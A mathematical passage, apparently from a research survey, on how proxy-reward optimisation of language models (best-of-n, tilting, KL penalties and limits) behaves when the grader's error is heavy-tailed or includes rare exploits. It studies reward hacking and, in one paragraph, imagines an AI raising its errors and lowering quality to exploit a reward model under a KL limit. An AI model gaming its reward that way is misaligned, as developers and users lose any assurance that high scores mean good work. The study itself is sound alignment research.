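Selection and tilting change a response's probability based only on its score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves this for the tilted policy. Mean quality at a given score is therefore the same for both methods, which differ only in how often each score occurs.

In this model, mean quality rises almost one for one with the score s until s is about 4.5, then falls to 1/s as exploits replace ordinary responses. Policies that use a threshold or best-of-n can put most of their probability on scores near 4.5. The tilted policy in the comparison above puts 97% of its probability on ordinary responses with scores around 1, and most of the rest on exploits with scores far above 4.5.

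The shape of I_U explains why no tilt can do otherwise. To leading order, the typical score under a tilt of λ is the t that minimises I_U(t) − λt. Geometrically, this is where a straight line of slope λ, raised from below, first touches the graph of I_U. For λ below 1/s, the line touches the parabola t²/2 at t = λ. For λ above 1/s, there is no point of contact, because the part of the graph for the error route rises with slope only 1/s and eventually falls below the line.

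A line below the graph of I_U can touch it only where I_U equals its convex hull, the highest convex curve that never rises above I_U. The hull follows t²/2 up to t = 1/s and then continues along the tangent, t/s − 1/(2s²). This tangent is parallel to the error route's curve and lies log(1/ε) below it. For t above 1/s, the quality route lies above the hull by (t − 1/s)²/2, and the crossover is where this gap reaches log(1/ε). The hull does not depend on ε, so a tilt leads to the same typical quality whether exploits occur once in a hundred responses or once in a billion, though exploits do change the mean proxy reward.

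The same disagreement between conditioning and tilting occurs in statistical physics. *Equivalence and nonequivalence of ensembles* (Touchette, 2014) compares two standard descriptions of a system of many particles. The microcanonical ensemble fixes the system's energy, which is like conditioning on an exact score, and the canonical ensemble fixes its temperature, which is a form of tilting. Touchette proves that the two descriptions agree in the limit of many particles wherever the entropy, the negative of the rate function, is concave. If the entropy is not concave over some range of energies, no temperature makes energies in that range typical. The mean energy jumps over the range as the temperature changes, which is a first-order phase transition.

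When the typical value jumps under tilting, it usually lands on a value beyond the region it skips. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* gives an example in which a variable is centred on −1 or +1 with equal probability. As the tilt passes zero, the typical value jumps from −1 to +1, skipping everything in between. With the rare exploit, the skipped region starts at 1/s and extends to infinity, so there is no value beyond it to jump to, and typical quality stops at 1/s.

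*Large Deviation Principles and Complete Equivalence and Nonequivalence Results* shows that the typical states of a tilted system are always typical states at some fixed energy, but that the reverse fails where the entropy is not concave. Touchette derives the first result from the fact that a tilted distribution is exactly a mixture of the distributions at each fixed energy.

A finite sample can exceed the ceiling on quality. Suppose a developer draws n responses and picks one at random with weights proportional to exp(λU). Levien and GrandPre analyse this kind of weighting for normal scores. For large samples, the weighted average is about λ until λ reaches √(2 log n), and then it stays at the sample's maximum. With n = 1,000, this happens at a λ of about 3.7. When ε is 10⁻⁴, nine in ten samples of this size contain no exploit, and in those a tilt of λ = 2 gives an average quality of about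 2, twice the ceiling for s = 1. The ideal tilted policy cannot avoid exploits by chance in this way, because it gives some probability to exploits of every size. A real training run also samples a finite number of responses, so it may exceed the ceiling until it first samples a large exploit.

### When best-of-n and tilting agree

Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and tilting agree for long responses, and this kind of exploit doesn't contradict their result because their assumptions exclude it. They assume that tokens are drawn independently from a single distribution over a finite vocabulary, that every token in the vocabulary has a probability above some positive floor, and that the reward is a sum of bounded token rewards. For responses of m tokens, the number of samples grows as n = exp(mδ), with δ fixed and not too large. Under these conditions, the KL divergence between best-of-n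 and the tilted policy, divided by m, goes to zero as m goes to infinity.

The proof has three steps. First, best-of-n has a divergence of at most log n = mδ from the reference policy, so it stays within the tilted policy's budget. Second, the winning sample uses each token nearly as often as the tilted policy does, so its reward per token is nearly the same. Third, if a policy is within the budget and its mean reward is r below the tilted policy's, its divergence from the tilted policy is at most λr.

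The last step does not need the assumptions about tokens, so it also applies to the rare exploit. When both policies have the same divergence, the bound becomes an equality. At 9.3 nats, the shortfall in mean proxy reward is about 5.6 and λ is almost 1, so best-of-29,000 is about 5.6 nats from the tilted policy. The theorem holds only because additive rewards make the shortfall per token vanish.

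Additive rewards also guarantee a convex rate function. If one token mixture gives a low average reward and another a high one, a response can use the first for half its length and the second for the other half. Its average reward is then halfway between the two. Each half contributes half of its mixture's rate, so the rate function at the midpoint is at most the average of its values at the two original rewards. This does not work for an exploit that is either present or absent, because half of the log-improbability log(1/ε) does not produce half an exploit. Touchette describes a parallel in physics. Systems with short-range forces have concave entropies because they can be divided into parts whose energies nearly add up. This argument fails for long-range forces such as gravity, so the entropy need not be concave.

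Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the agreement to models with memory, in which the next token may depend on a fixed number of earlier ones. The text then forms a Markov chain over contexts. The result requires a finite set of contexts and a chain that starts from its long-run distribution, can get from any context to any other, and does not cycle with a fixed period. The reward must also be a sum over pairs of adjacent contexts. Some rewards, such as penalties for repetition, have this form, but a reward model that gives a complete response one score need not.

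A model that can enter a loop and never leave it violates the second requirement. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* notes that the usual theorem for calculating a rate function from tilted averages may not apply to chains of this kind. The extended result is therefore unlikely to apply to the citation loop, even if the loop's credit adds up from one repetition to the next.

For single-token responses, Balasundaram and Rameshwar find exactly when best-of-n and tilting give the same policy. Best-of-n multiplies the probability density of a response with reward r by n F(r)^(n−1), where F(r) is the fraction of responses with a lower reward, and tilting multiplies it by a constant times e^(λr). With continuous rewards, these factors match only if F(r) = exp(a(r − b)) up to a maximum reward b, for some positive a. Such a distribution has a long tail of poor responses, whereas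 the rare exploit has a long upper tail and no maximum reward.

The two policies can also agree closely in small discrete cases. For a uniform vocabulary of d tokens with a matching logarithmic reward, their divergence is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), or 0.000016 nats for n = 10 and d = 100. Yang and colleagues report similarly close agreement in simulations with random token probabilities and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible tokens, the divergence never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000.

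Random rewards of this kind are unlikely to include a one-in-10,000 exploit with an enormous score. Even where the limit theorem applies, the two methods can have a small divergence per token and still behave very differently. If best-of-n returned an exploit half the time and the tilted policy did so once in 10,000 responses, that difference alone would add only 3.9 nats to the divergence, or 0.004 nats per token over a 1,000-token response. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the two methods also share a rate function for atypical outputs, but their theorem covers only typical ones.

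## Heavy-tailed error under selection: one large mistake

With exponential error, each further unit of error lowers its log-probability by the same number of nats, and quality settles at a fixed level under strong selection. With a heavier tail, each further unit lowers the log-probability by less than the one before. High-scoring responses then get their scores from a single large scoring mistake, and their quality falls back towards the reference policy's average.

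### Contours that bend inwards

Thomas and Kwa illustrate the change with a map in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. Each point on the map is a pair of values (X, V), and brighter points are more probable. If both densities are proportional to exp(−|x|^c), pairs with the same |x|^c + |v|^c are equally probable and form a contour. The contours are circles for c = 2, diamonds for c = 1, and four-pointed stars with sides that bend inwards for c below 1.

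Responses with a proxy reward of t lie on the line x + v = t, and the most probable ones are where an expanding contour first touches that line. A circle, which corresponds to a convex rate function, touches it in the middle. A diamond, which corresponds to a linear one, touches it along a whole side. A star, which corresponds to a concave one, touches it only at two of its tips, where one variable is close to t and the other is close to zero.

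In Thomas and Kwa's star example, c = 1/2 for both variables. A high-scoring response is then equally likely to be almost all quality or almost all error, so mean quality is about t/2 and keeps rising. A small difference between the two tails is enough to change this. If the 99th-percentile error is twice as large as the 99th-percentile quality, error accounts for practically every very high score, and mean quality returns to its unoptimised level. If quality has the heavier tail, quality accounts for practically every very high score, and error returns to its mean.

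The post also examines one case as the threshold t rises. The error density is proportional to exp(−2√|x|), and the density of quality V falls roughly as exp(−v^0.8). The mean quality of the selected responses rises at first, then declines as those with V close to t make up a shrinking share. Comparing the exponents puts the crossover from quality to error as the likelier source of a high score at t = 2^(10/3), or about 10.1, where both log densities have fallen by 6.3 nats. At t = 150, the log density has fallen by 24.5 nats for error and 55.1 for quality.

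Eric Neyman had described the same rise and fall shortly before, in a post called *How much do you believe your results?* Thomas and Kwa wrote theirs independently but call it something of a sequel to his.

The star-shaped contours depend on the independence of quality and error as well as on heavy tails. One reader of Thomas and Kwa's post suggested joint densities of the form exp(−(ax² + by²)^c), whose contours are ellipses for every c. For these densities, mean quality is proportional to the score no matter how heavy the tails are, just as it is for normal variables.

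### Five hundred small merits and one mistake

Quality and error can have different kinds of tail. Suppose an automatic grader scores long mathematical proofs. A proof's quality V is the sum of 500 independent contributions, one per step, each normal with variance 1, so V is normal with variance M = 500 and a standard deviation of about 22. The grader also makes one error about the proof as a whole, with I_X(x) = x^c and c below 1. The error therefore has a stretched-exponential tail, which is heavier than an exponential but lighter than a power law.

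A proof can reach a score of t through quality alone, at a cost of t²/(2M) nats. It can also get x from the error and the rest from quality, at a cost of

(t − x)²/(2M) + x^c.

The crossover follows by direct calculation from two conditions. The split must be the cheapest one available near x, so the marginal costs must match: (t − x)/M = c x^(c−1). The total must also equal t²/(2M), the cost of quality alone. Eliminating t from the two equations gives x^(2−c) = 2M(1 − c), and therefore

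x = (2M(1 − c))^(1/(2−c)) and t× = x (2 − c) / (2(1 − c)).

Just below t×, the most probable high-scoring proof gets its whole score from quality. Just above t×, it has an error of x, and quality contributes only c/(2 − c) of the score. This fraction depends only on the tail exponent, not on M.

For M = 500 and c = 1/2, the error at the crossover is about 63 and t× is about 94.5. Either route requires 8.93 nats, which corresponds to n× of about 7,500 in best-of-n. Quality drops from 94.5 to 31.5, which is a third of the score. The next table shows how much these values depend on c.

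| Tail exponent c | Error at the crossover | t× | Cost in nats | Quality just above t× | Quality's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 43.9 | 51.3 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 14% |
| 1/2 | 63.0 | 94.5 | 8.9 | 31.5 | 33% |
| 3/4 | 82.9 | 207 | 42.9 | 124 | 60% |

At c = 3/4, best-of-n cannot practically reach the crossover, because 42.9 nats corresponds to about 4 × 10¹⁸ samples. As c approaches 1, t× approaches M and the drop disappears. Quality then plateaus at M, as it does for exponential error.

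Quality keeps falling beyond the crossover. The marginal-cost condition gives v = M c x^(c−1), which shrinks as the error grows. Each further unit of error adds less cost than the last, so the lowest-cost way to reach a higher score uses more error and less quality. For c = 1/2, quality is 18.6 at a score of 200 and 7.9 at a score of 1,000.

### How sudden the drop is

The jump from 94.5 to 31.5 is a leading-order result. Calculating exact values requires the full distribution of the error, so let P(X > x) = exp(−√x) for every x ≥ 0. Numerical integration then gives the following figures for a developer who keeps every proof with U ≥ t.

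| Threshold t | Proofs that pass | Share that would pass on quality alone | Mean quality | Leading-order quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 160 | 58% | 56 | 60 |
| 70 | 1 in 500 | 43% | 57 | 70 |
| 80 | 1 in 1,500 | 26% | 53 | 80 |
| 94.5 | 1 in 5,800 | 7% | 40 | 94.5 or 31.5 |
| 200 | 1 in 970,000 | practically none | 19 | 19 |

Mean quality peaks at about 57.5 near t = 68, when one proof in 400 passes. By the leading-order crossover at t = 94.5, it has fallen by nearly a third, and only 7% of the proofs that pass would do so on quality alone. The decline is gradual because intermediate mixtures of quality and error are still common. At the crossover, the two routes to passing are equally probable to leading order, and the log-probability of the least probable mixture between them is only 1.4 nats lower than that of either route.

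In this model, all these quantities grow in proportion to M^(c/(2−c)), which is the cube root of M when c = 1/2. With 500,000 steps instead of 500, the barrier between the routes would be ten times as high, about 14 nats, and the drop would be much sharper.

Large errors become a locally most probable way to reach a high score before they become the most probable way overall. For M = 500 and c = 1/2, a mixture with a large error first becomes a local minimum of the negative log-probability at t = 75, where it consists of 25 units of error and 50 of quality. Its negative log-probability is 7.5 nats, compared with 5.6 nats for quality alone. At scores between 75 and 94.5, a developer who looked only for the most probable kind of high-scoring proof would find no sign of the large errors.

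### The one-big-jump principle

Probability theorists have studied the same competition in sums of many independent, identically distributed variables. They call the "catastrophe principle" mentioned earlier, by which a very large heavy-tailed sum comes from one huge term, the one-big-jump principle. For N terms and a high enough threshold, the probability that the sum exceeds the threshold is close to N times the probability that a single term does, because any of the N terms could be the large one.

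*Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* (Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel, 2026) traces the result for stretched-exponential tails to A.V. Nagaev's work in the 1960s. Many later papers extended it to other heavy-tailed distributions and to weighted sums. For moderately large sums, though, the central limit theorem gives the right rate, and all terms contribute a little.

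An explicit formula for the transition between these two regimes came later. Brosset, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Large deviations at the transition for sums of Weibull-like random variables*, consider n terms with mean zero, variance σ² and a tail that satisfies log P(X ≥ x) ~ −q x^c. If the sum is much smaller than n^(1/(2−c)), the rate is the Gaussian one. If it is much larger, one term supplies the sum. At x_n = C n^(1/(2−c)), the rate is the minimum over s between 0 and 1 of

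q(1 − s)^c / C^(2−c) + s²/(2σ²),

multiplied by x_n²/n. Here s is the fraction of the sum that the ordinary terms supply together, and 1 − s is the fraction from the large one.

This is the calculation for the graded proofs in another notation, with the ordinary terms in place of quality and the large term in place of error. The proof of the theorem separates the two parts in the same way. It caps the size of ordinary terms, shows that the capped terms behave like a normal variable, and then uses the contraction principle to combine them with one term above the cap. For c = 1/2 and q = σ = 1, the critical value of C is 1.5, so the formula gives t× = 1.5 × 500^(2/3), or 94.5. At that point the ordinary terms' share falls from 1 to c/(2 − c).

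Brosset and colleagues' result concerns the limit of many terms. For finite sums, Bassanoni and Hamdi (2026), in *Beyond the Big Jump*, describe a broad intermediate range in which one large term typically coexists with many smaller ones. They multiply the one-big-jump formula by a correction factor for each remaining term, and calculate that factor as a series in powers of 1/x². Convergence to the one-big-jump formula is especially slow as c approaches 1. This is consistent with the graded proofs, where quality still supplies most of the score just after the crossover if c is 3/4.

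Power laws have a cleaner split. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (Berger, Birkner and Yuan, 2023) studies distributions whose sums still obey the central limit theorem but whose tails fall roughly as x^(−β), with β of at least 2. For β above 2 and unit variance, the crossover from many moderate terms to one large term comes at a sum of about √((β − 2) n log n). This formula assumes that any of the n terms could be the large one. With only one possible error, as for the graded proofs, the same comparison of exponents gives √(βM log M), so the crossover comes at a larger sum.

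Near the changeover, the largest term makes up either almost none or almost all of the sum. In the limit, intermediate shares do not occur, though they do with stretched exponentials. This agrees with the formula c/(2 − c), which goes to zero as c does.

Berger and colleagues also prove that, once a big jump has occurred, the joint distribution of the other terms converges to that of n − 1 ordinary draws. If the large term is a scoring error and the other terms are the steps of a proof, a very high score therefore gives no information about the steps, and the proof is on average no better than any other.

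When several scores must all be high, more than one large mistake can be responsible. Gantert and colleagues study sums of vectors with k components and prove that when every component of the sum is large, at most k large vectors usually account for it, though one vector can contribute to several components. By analogy, a response that must score highly on both helpfulness and accuracy might do so through one mistake that raises both scores or through a separate mistake for each. How the transition from the Gaussian regime works for vectors is still an open question.

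### When quality is heavy-tailed too

In the next constructed case, a grader has a rare fault that occurs with probability ε and inflates the score. Quality and the size of the inflation both have stretched-exponential tails with the same exponent c, but different scales:

I_V(v) = (v/s_V)^c and I_X(x) = log(1/ε) + (x/s_X)^c, with s_V < s_X.

Both curves are concave, so the cheapest way to a high score uses either quality or error alone. The two routes have equal costs when (t/s_V)^c − (t/s_X)^c = log(1/ε). In best-of-n, log n× equals (t×/s_V)^c, and so

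n× = ε^(−1/(1 − (s_V/s_X)^c)).

With ε = 0.001 and c = 1/2, the scale ratio has a very large effect:

| Error scale relative to quality scale | n× |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 17 billion |
| 4 | 1 million |
| 100 | about 2,200 |

If s_V = 1 and s_X = 4, the crossover is at a score of about 191. There, the most probable quality falls from about 191 to roughly zero because error can account for the whole score. As the error scale grows, n× approaches 1/ε, the same lower limit as for the rare exploit with exponential payoffs.

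A heavier tail can postpone this crossover if quality and error share it. With a scale ratio of 4, lowering c from 1/2 to 1/4 raises n× from 1 million to about 17 billion. Each unit of log-improbability then adds so much quality that the error makes up for its rarity only at a larger n. If the error scale is no larger than the quality scale, error never becomes the more likely source of high proxy reward.

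### Back to the mean

Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues gives conditions for a complete return to the unoptimised mean. Let V and X be independent. The theorem requires that

- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) tends to 2 for two independent copies of X;
- t^p P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero for some p > 1.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t goes to infinity.

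Subexponentiality is a form of the one-big-jump principle. The sum of two independent copies exceeds a high level almost always because one of them does. Either copy can be the large one, so the ratio of the sum's tail probability to a single copy's tends to 2. For an exponential variable with mean 1, that ratio at level x is 1 + x, which grows without bound because the two copies can share the total in many ways. Power laws, lognormal distributions and tails like exp(−x^c) with 0 < c < 1 are all subexponential.

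To prove the theorem, Kwa and colleagues compare the distribution of V before and after selection. Selection multiplies the density at quality v by a factor proportional to

Q(v) = P(X > t − v)/P(X > t).

If Q(v) were 1 everywhere, selection would leave quality unchanged. The proof divides the possible values of V into four regions, using a margin h(t) that goes to infinity slowly. The paper's illustration uses t = 25 and h(t) = 4.

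Responses of **very low quality** (below −4 in the illustration) need an even larger error than usual to be selected, so selection makes them rarer. Because V has a finite mean, they contribute less to the mean as the margin grows.

For responses of ordinary quality (between −4 and 4), a few units of quality hardly change the chance of passing when t is large, because the tail of X is nearly flat near t. If P(X > x) = exp(−√x), a response with 10 extra units of quality is 67% more likely to pass than an average one at t = 100, but only 5% more likely at t = 10,000. Selection therefore barely changes the shape of V's distribution in this range.

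**Middling quality (between 4 and 21).** Here the response needs a fair amount of both quality and error. This region's contribution to the mean has to vanish even after multiplication by v, which can be large. The printed proof replaces v with its upper limit t and then uses a bound that can fail when the margin grows very slowly. Keeping v inside the integral fixes this step. Under the third condition, the contribution of qualities above z to the mean of V becomes negligible relative to P(X > z). Subexponentiality then makes the probability of combining two moderately large values negligible relative to P(X > t).

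A response with very high quality (above 21) needs little or no error to pass, but such quality is so much rarer than an error of size t that it adds nothing to the mean in the limit.

The factor t^p in the third condition matters because rare responses with very high quality can raise the average. Suppose P(V > t) = t^(−3.5) and P(X > t) = t^(−3) for large t. Error then explains nearly every very high score. At t = 10,000, only about 1% of passing responses score high because of quality, but their average quality is about 14,000, so they contribute around 140 to the mean. This contribution grows like √t, so mean quality goes to infinity even though the crossover has happened and the typical selected response is no better than average. For power laws, the theorem's condition is that the exponent of quality exceeds the exponent of error by more than 1.

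Kwa and colleagues also ran their best-of-n simulations with heavy-tailed error, keeping the standard deviations at 2 for quality and 1 for error. Quality was either normal or Student t with 10 degrees of freedom, and error was either lognormal or Student t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom. With normal error, quality had kept rising as n grew. In five of the six combinations with heavy-tailed error, quality rose and then began to decline at an n between roughly 100 and 1,000. In the sixth, where quality had a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom and error had one with 5, quality peaked near the largest n simulated.

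A rough calculation agrees with these results. With normally distributed quality and the error with 3 degrees of freedom, quality and error are equally likely to exceed a score of about 6.3, each with a probability of about one in 1,200. With a much heavier-tailed error, from a Lévy distribution, quality never rose significantly above zero, so quality does not always reach a useful peak before returning to its mean.

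### Three limits for bounded quality

Under Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 6, selection raises quality without limit if the error is sufficiently light-tailed. This cannot happen for the many measures of quality that have a maximum, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyze this bounded case in *Whether or Where?*, assuming that the error is independent of quality. Their result depends on λ*, the limit of the slope of −log f_X(x) as x grows, where f_X is the density of the error. For standard error distributions, λ* is also the limiting slope of I_X.

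At a very high score s, a response with quality v needs an error of s − v. The density of that error is proportional to f_X(s − v), which behaves like a constant times exp(λ* v). An extreme score therefore has the same effect on quality as a tilt of λ*:

E[V | U = s] → E[V exp(λ* V)] / E[exp(λ* V)].

Three outcomes are possible. If λ* is infinite, as for normal error, mean quality goes to its maximum. If λ* is positive and finite, as for Laplace error, it goes to a plateau between the unoptimised mean and the maximum. If λ* is zero, as for Student t, Pareto and lognormal error, mean quality returns to the unoptimised mean. For quality spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the formula gives these limits:

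| Error | λ* | Mean quality at extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | infinite | 1 |
| Laplace with scale 0.2 | 5 | 0.81 |
| Laplace with scale 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Student t | 0 | 0.5 |

The value of 0.58 is the one El-Mhamdi and Hoang found for uniform quality and exponential error, which has the same right-hand tail.

Best-of-n has the same limits as n grows. Gui and colleagues also prove that if heavy-tailed error brings mean quality back to that of a randomly picked response, and some n does better than random picking, then mean quality is highest at a finite n. A developer with such a grader should not draw as many samples as possible.

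The return to the unoptimised mean can be extremely slow. For a Student t error with ν degrees of freedom, the remaining advantage over that mean eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). The largest of n errors grows like n^(1/ν), and the slope of I_X at x is about ν/x, so the effective tilt shrinks at the same rate. Halving the advantage takes about 6 times as many samples for ν = 2.5 and about a billion times as many for ν = 30. As expected, Gui and colleagues' simulations with up to 512 samples showed no decline for ν = 30.

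A developer may be unable to detect a heavy tail in advance. A mixture that is almost entirely normal but has a small heavy-tailed component also has λ* = 0. Gui and colleagues show that changing the relation between score and quality only in the top fraction δ of scores changes the mean quality of best-of-n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the range of quality. If the relation changes only in the top millionth of scores, mean quality at n = 1,000 changes by at most 0.1% of the range. Mean quality can therefore rise up to n = 1,000 and still fall all the way back to its value without selection at a much larger n.

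### Is a return to the start a catastrophe?

Thomas and Kwa call the return to the unoptimised mean "catastrophic Goodhart". One reader of their posts objected to "catastrophic", arguing that ending up where one started is not very bad, apart from the wasted effort. An AI company might even take the theorem as reassurance that optimisation does no harm in the worst case.

The authors replied that they had considered this connotation but had not found a better name. They were thinking of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning model loses its ability to do one task after training on another, but does not do worse than chance at the first. They had also chosen to study independent error, which cannot push mean quality below its starting point under this kind of selection. They considered cases where optimising a proxy damages the true goal more important overall, but other researchers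 had already formalised those.

Their second argument was that the starting point may itself be bad. Developers train a base model first and then rely on further training to make it behave as intended. If that training adds no true quality, the resulting model is no better aligned than the base model. They added that for a superintelligent system, the equivalent of an unoptimised outcome might be a world in a random state, which would be a global catastrophe.

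The example that motivated their posts is a developer who generates random documents and keeps one that human raters consider an excellent plan for making AI safe. If the raters' errors are heavy-tailed and the quality of the plans is not, selecting for a sufficiently high rating yields a plan that is no better than a random document. Someone who trusts the rating and acts on the plan could do a great deal of harm, even though the rating doesn't make the plan worse.

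Theorem 5 proves only that the gains from selection disappear, leaving quality where it started. It would be a mistake to find this reassuring, because the result depends on error being independent of true quality. If large errors occur mainly on bad responses, selection can make quality worse than it was at the start.

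## Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty or a KL limit

Training with a KL penalty depends on the size of the scores, whereas thresholds and best-of-n use only their ranking. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(λU) is infinite for every positive λ, so the tilted policy does not exist. The training objective then has no maximum, however large the penalty weight β is.

### A large score for almost no divergence

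Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues explains this with a simple construction. Choose a high score t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, and scale down the rest to make room. Each of the raised responses scores more than t, so together they add at least about (c/t) × t = c to the mean score. The KL divergence from π0 is at most about

(c/t) · I_U(t),

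because a fraction c/t of the responses have become more probable, by a factor of at most 1/P(U > t). Under a heavy tail, I_U(t) grows more slowly than t. The divergence therefore goes to zero as t rises, while the gain in mean score stays at c or more. Since c can be any number, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean score and an arbitrarily small divergence.

For example, let P(U > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, and let c = 10. Responses above t have an average score of 1.5t, so the mean rises by about 15 in every row.

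| t | Probability of a score above t under π0 | Probability after the change | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

This is not possible with lighter tails. For exponential scores with mean s, the same calculation gives a divergence of about c/s at every t, and for normal scores the divergence grows with t.

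Finance researchers had already studied this problem. In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) examined how wrong a forecast of average losses could be if the true distribution lies within a given KL divergence of the assumed one. If the assumed distribution has a tail heavier than exponential, any KL limit above zero allows distributions with an infinite mean, so the worst-case error is infinite.

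### From scores to language models

Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends Theorem 1 from distributions of scores to language models, which choose one token at a time. It relies on two properties of text generation: adding a given token to a text always gives the same result, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof multiplies the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its score. It then defines a policy that reproduces this new distribution exactly by picking each next token with the probability the distribution implies. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the two distributions of texts equals the divergence between the two distributions of scores.

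Theorem 2 shows that if a variable is light-tailed under π0, a bounded KL divergence keeps its mean bounded, and the mean approaches its value under π0 as the divergence goes to zero. If quality is standard normal under π0, its highest possible mean is √(2·KL).

Corollary 1 combines these results. If quality is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose mean proxy reward goes to infinity as their divergence goes to zero, while their mean quality ends up no higher than that of π0. Unlike the theorems on thresholds, the corollary does not require error and quality to be independent. Quality must be light-tailed because Theorem 1 would otherwise apply to it too, and a policy with a tiny divergence could have almost any mean quality.

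These theorems prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the last row of the table, the responses that matter have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under π0, so a training run that learns from its own samples would almost certainly never generate one. Kwa and colleagues point out that these policies are only one family of policies with high proxy reward. Under a KL penalty, they think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence both go to infinity, and quality might then rise too.

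### Capping the error

A cap on the error makes the tilted policy exist again and gives the crossover a definite value. The calculation below follows from the definitions and is not a published result. Let quality be independent of error, and replace every error above B with B. To leading order, the typical error under a tilt of λ is the x between 0 and B that minimises

I_X(x) − λx.

If I_X is concave, so is this expression, and its minimum lies at one end of the range. The typical error is therefore either close to zero or equal to B. The two ends are equal when I_X(B) = λB, which gives

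λ× = I_X(B)/B.

For P(X ≥ x) = x⁻³ and B = 100, I_X(B) is 3 log 100 = 13.8 nats, so λ× is about 0.14. This leading-order value is accurate here, since numerical integration shows that 51% of the responses have an error above 50 at this tilt. Mean error rises quickly, from 17 at λ = 0.12 to 76 at λ = 0.15.

This has the same form as Li and Liu's two-response crossover, with I_X(B) as the handicap and B as the score advantage. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of threshold in a model where an automatic judge overrates a set of rare bad outputs.

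When the error is heavy-tailed, raising the cap B lowers the crossover λ×, because I_X(B) grows more slowly than B. Raising B from 100 to a million lowers λ× from 0.14 to 0.00004. For exponential error with mean s, λ× would be 1/s at any cap.

### Why a limit does more harm than a penalty

Developers can restrain training by fixing either the KL penalty weight β or the KL divergence. The two methods behave very differently under heavy-tailed error, even though for each β there is a divergence that gives the same policy.

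If quality is standard normal, mean quality under a fixed penalty equals λ, as it did with light-tailed error. At λ = 1 and B = 100, nearly every response has an error close to 100, but mean quality is still 1. The error increases the divergence, which is about 14 nats instead of 0.5. If B were a million, mean quality would still be 1 and the divergence would be about 42 nats.

Under a fixed limit, quality and error draw on the same budget. The best policy is again a tilted one, with λ set so that the divergence equals the limit. Quality accounts for λ²/2 nats, which is only about 0.01 at the crossover. The error then absorbs up to 13.8 nats while λ hardly changes. To leading order, any limit between about 0.01 and 14 nats leaves mean quality near 0.14, although 14 nats would raise it to 5.3 if all of them went to quality. The exact values drift a little:

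| KL limit (nats) | Mean quality | Mean error | Mean quality if the whole limit went to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 43 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 78 | 4.5 |
| 13 | 0.18 | 97 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 100 | 6.3 |

Relaxing the limit from 1 nat to 13 would raise the mean score by about 86 points, of which 0.07 would come from higher quality. In the last row, almost every response already has the maximum error, so the remaining 6 nats go toward raising quality.

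The same numbers follow from comparing how much the mean score rises per nat of KL divergence in each case. Making responses with an error of 100 more common raises it by 100/13.8, or 7.2 points per nat. Raising mean quality when it is already v adds 1/v points per nat. Raising quality therefore adds more per nat only while v is below 0.14, the point at which 1/v falls to 7.2.

Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion informally. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how large the resulting errors are. Once the mean reward is large, the AI can make the errors larger without exceeding a KL limit by either exploiting the reward model less often or lowering quality. Lowering quality reduces reward much less, so they think mean quality probably ends up close to zero, its value under π0. The capped model supports this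 conclusion for independent error, but only while the limit is below I_X(B), the KL divergence needed to reach the largest error. Without a cap, a heavy-tailed error has no largest value, so quality stays low under any finite limit.

This matters in practice because, as Kwa and colleagues mention, developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. A penalty adjusted this way works like a limit. If the policy starts producing outputs with a large error, the divergence jumps, the controller raises β, and the higher β limits improvement in quality.

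### Bounded and reshaped rewards

One remedy is to bound the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it matters what the developer bounds. If training maximises a bounded function of the *mean* reward minus the KL divergence, the problem gets worse. The first term soon saturates, and then the objective can improve only if the divergence falls towards zero. Rare, enormous errors let a policy keep its mean reward high at almost no divergence, so all near-optimal policies have roughly the quality of π0.

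Bounding each response's score is safer. If all scores lie within a range of width 1, a tilt of λ can multiply the odds of one response against another by at most e^λ. At λ = 10 this factor is about 22,000, so an exploit that starts out a million times rarer than ordinary responses is still rarer after the tilt.

But a developer can cap only the total score U, because they cannot observe the error separately. Under a cap of C, a response whose error alone reaches C scores no higher for being good. As λ grows, the tilted policy approaches π0 restricted to responses with U ≥ C, which is threshold selection again. With standard normal quality and the uncapped x⁻³ error, mean quality under very strong optimisation is 0.03 for a cap of 100, 0.31 for 10 and 1.1 for 4. Lower caps work better in this example, but a cap that nearly every response reached would leave almost nothing to optimise.

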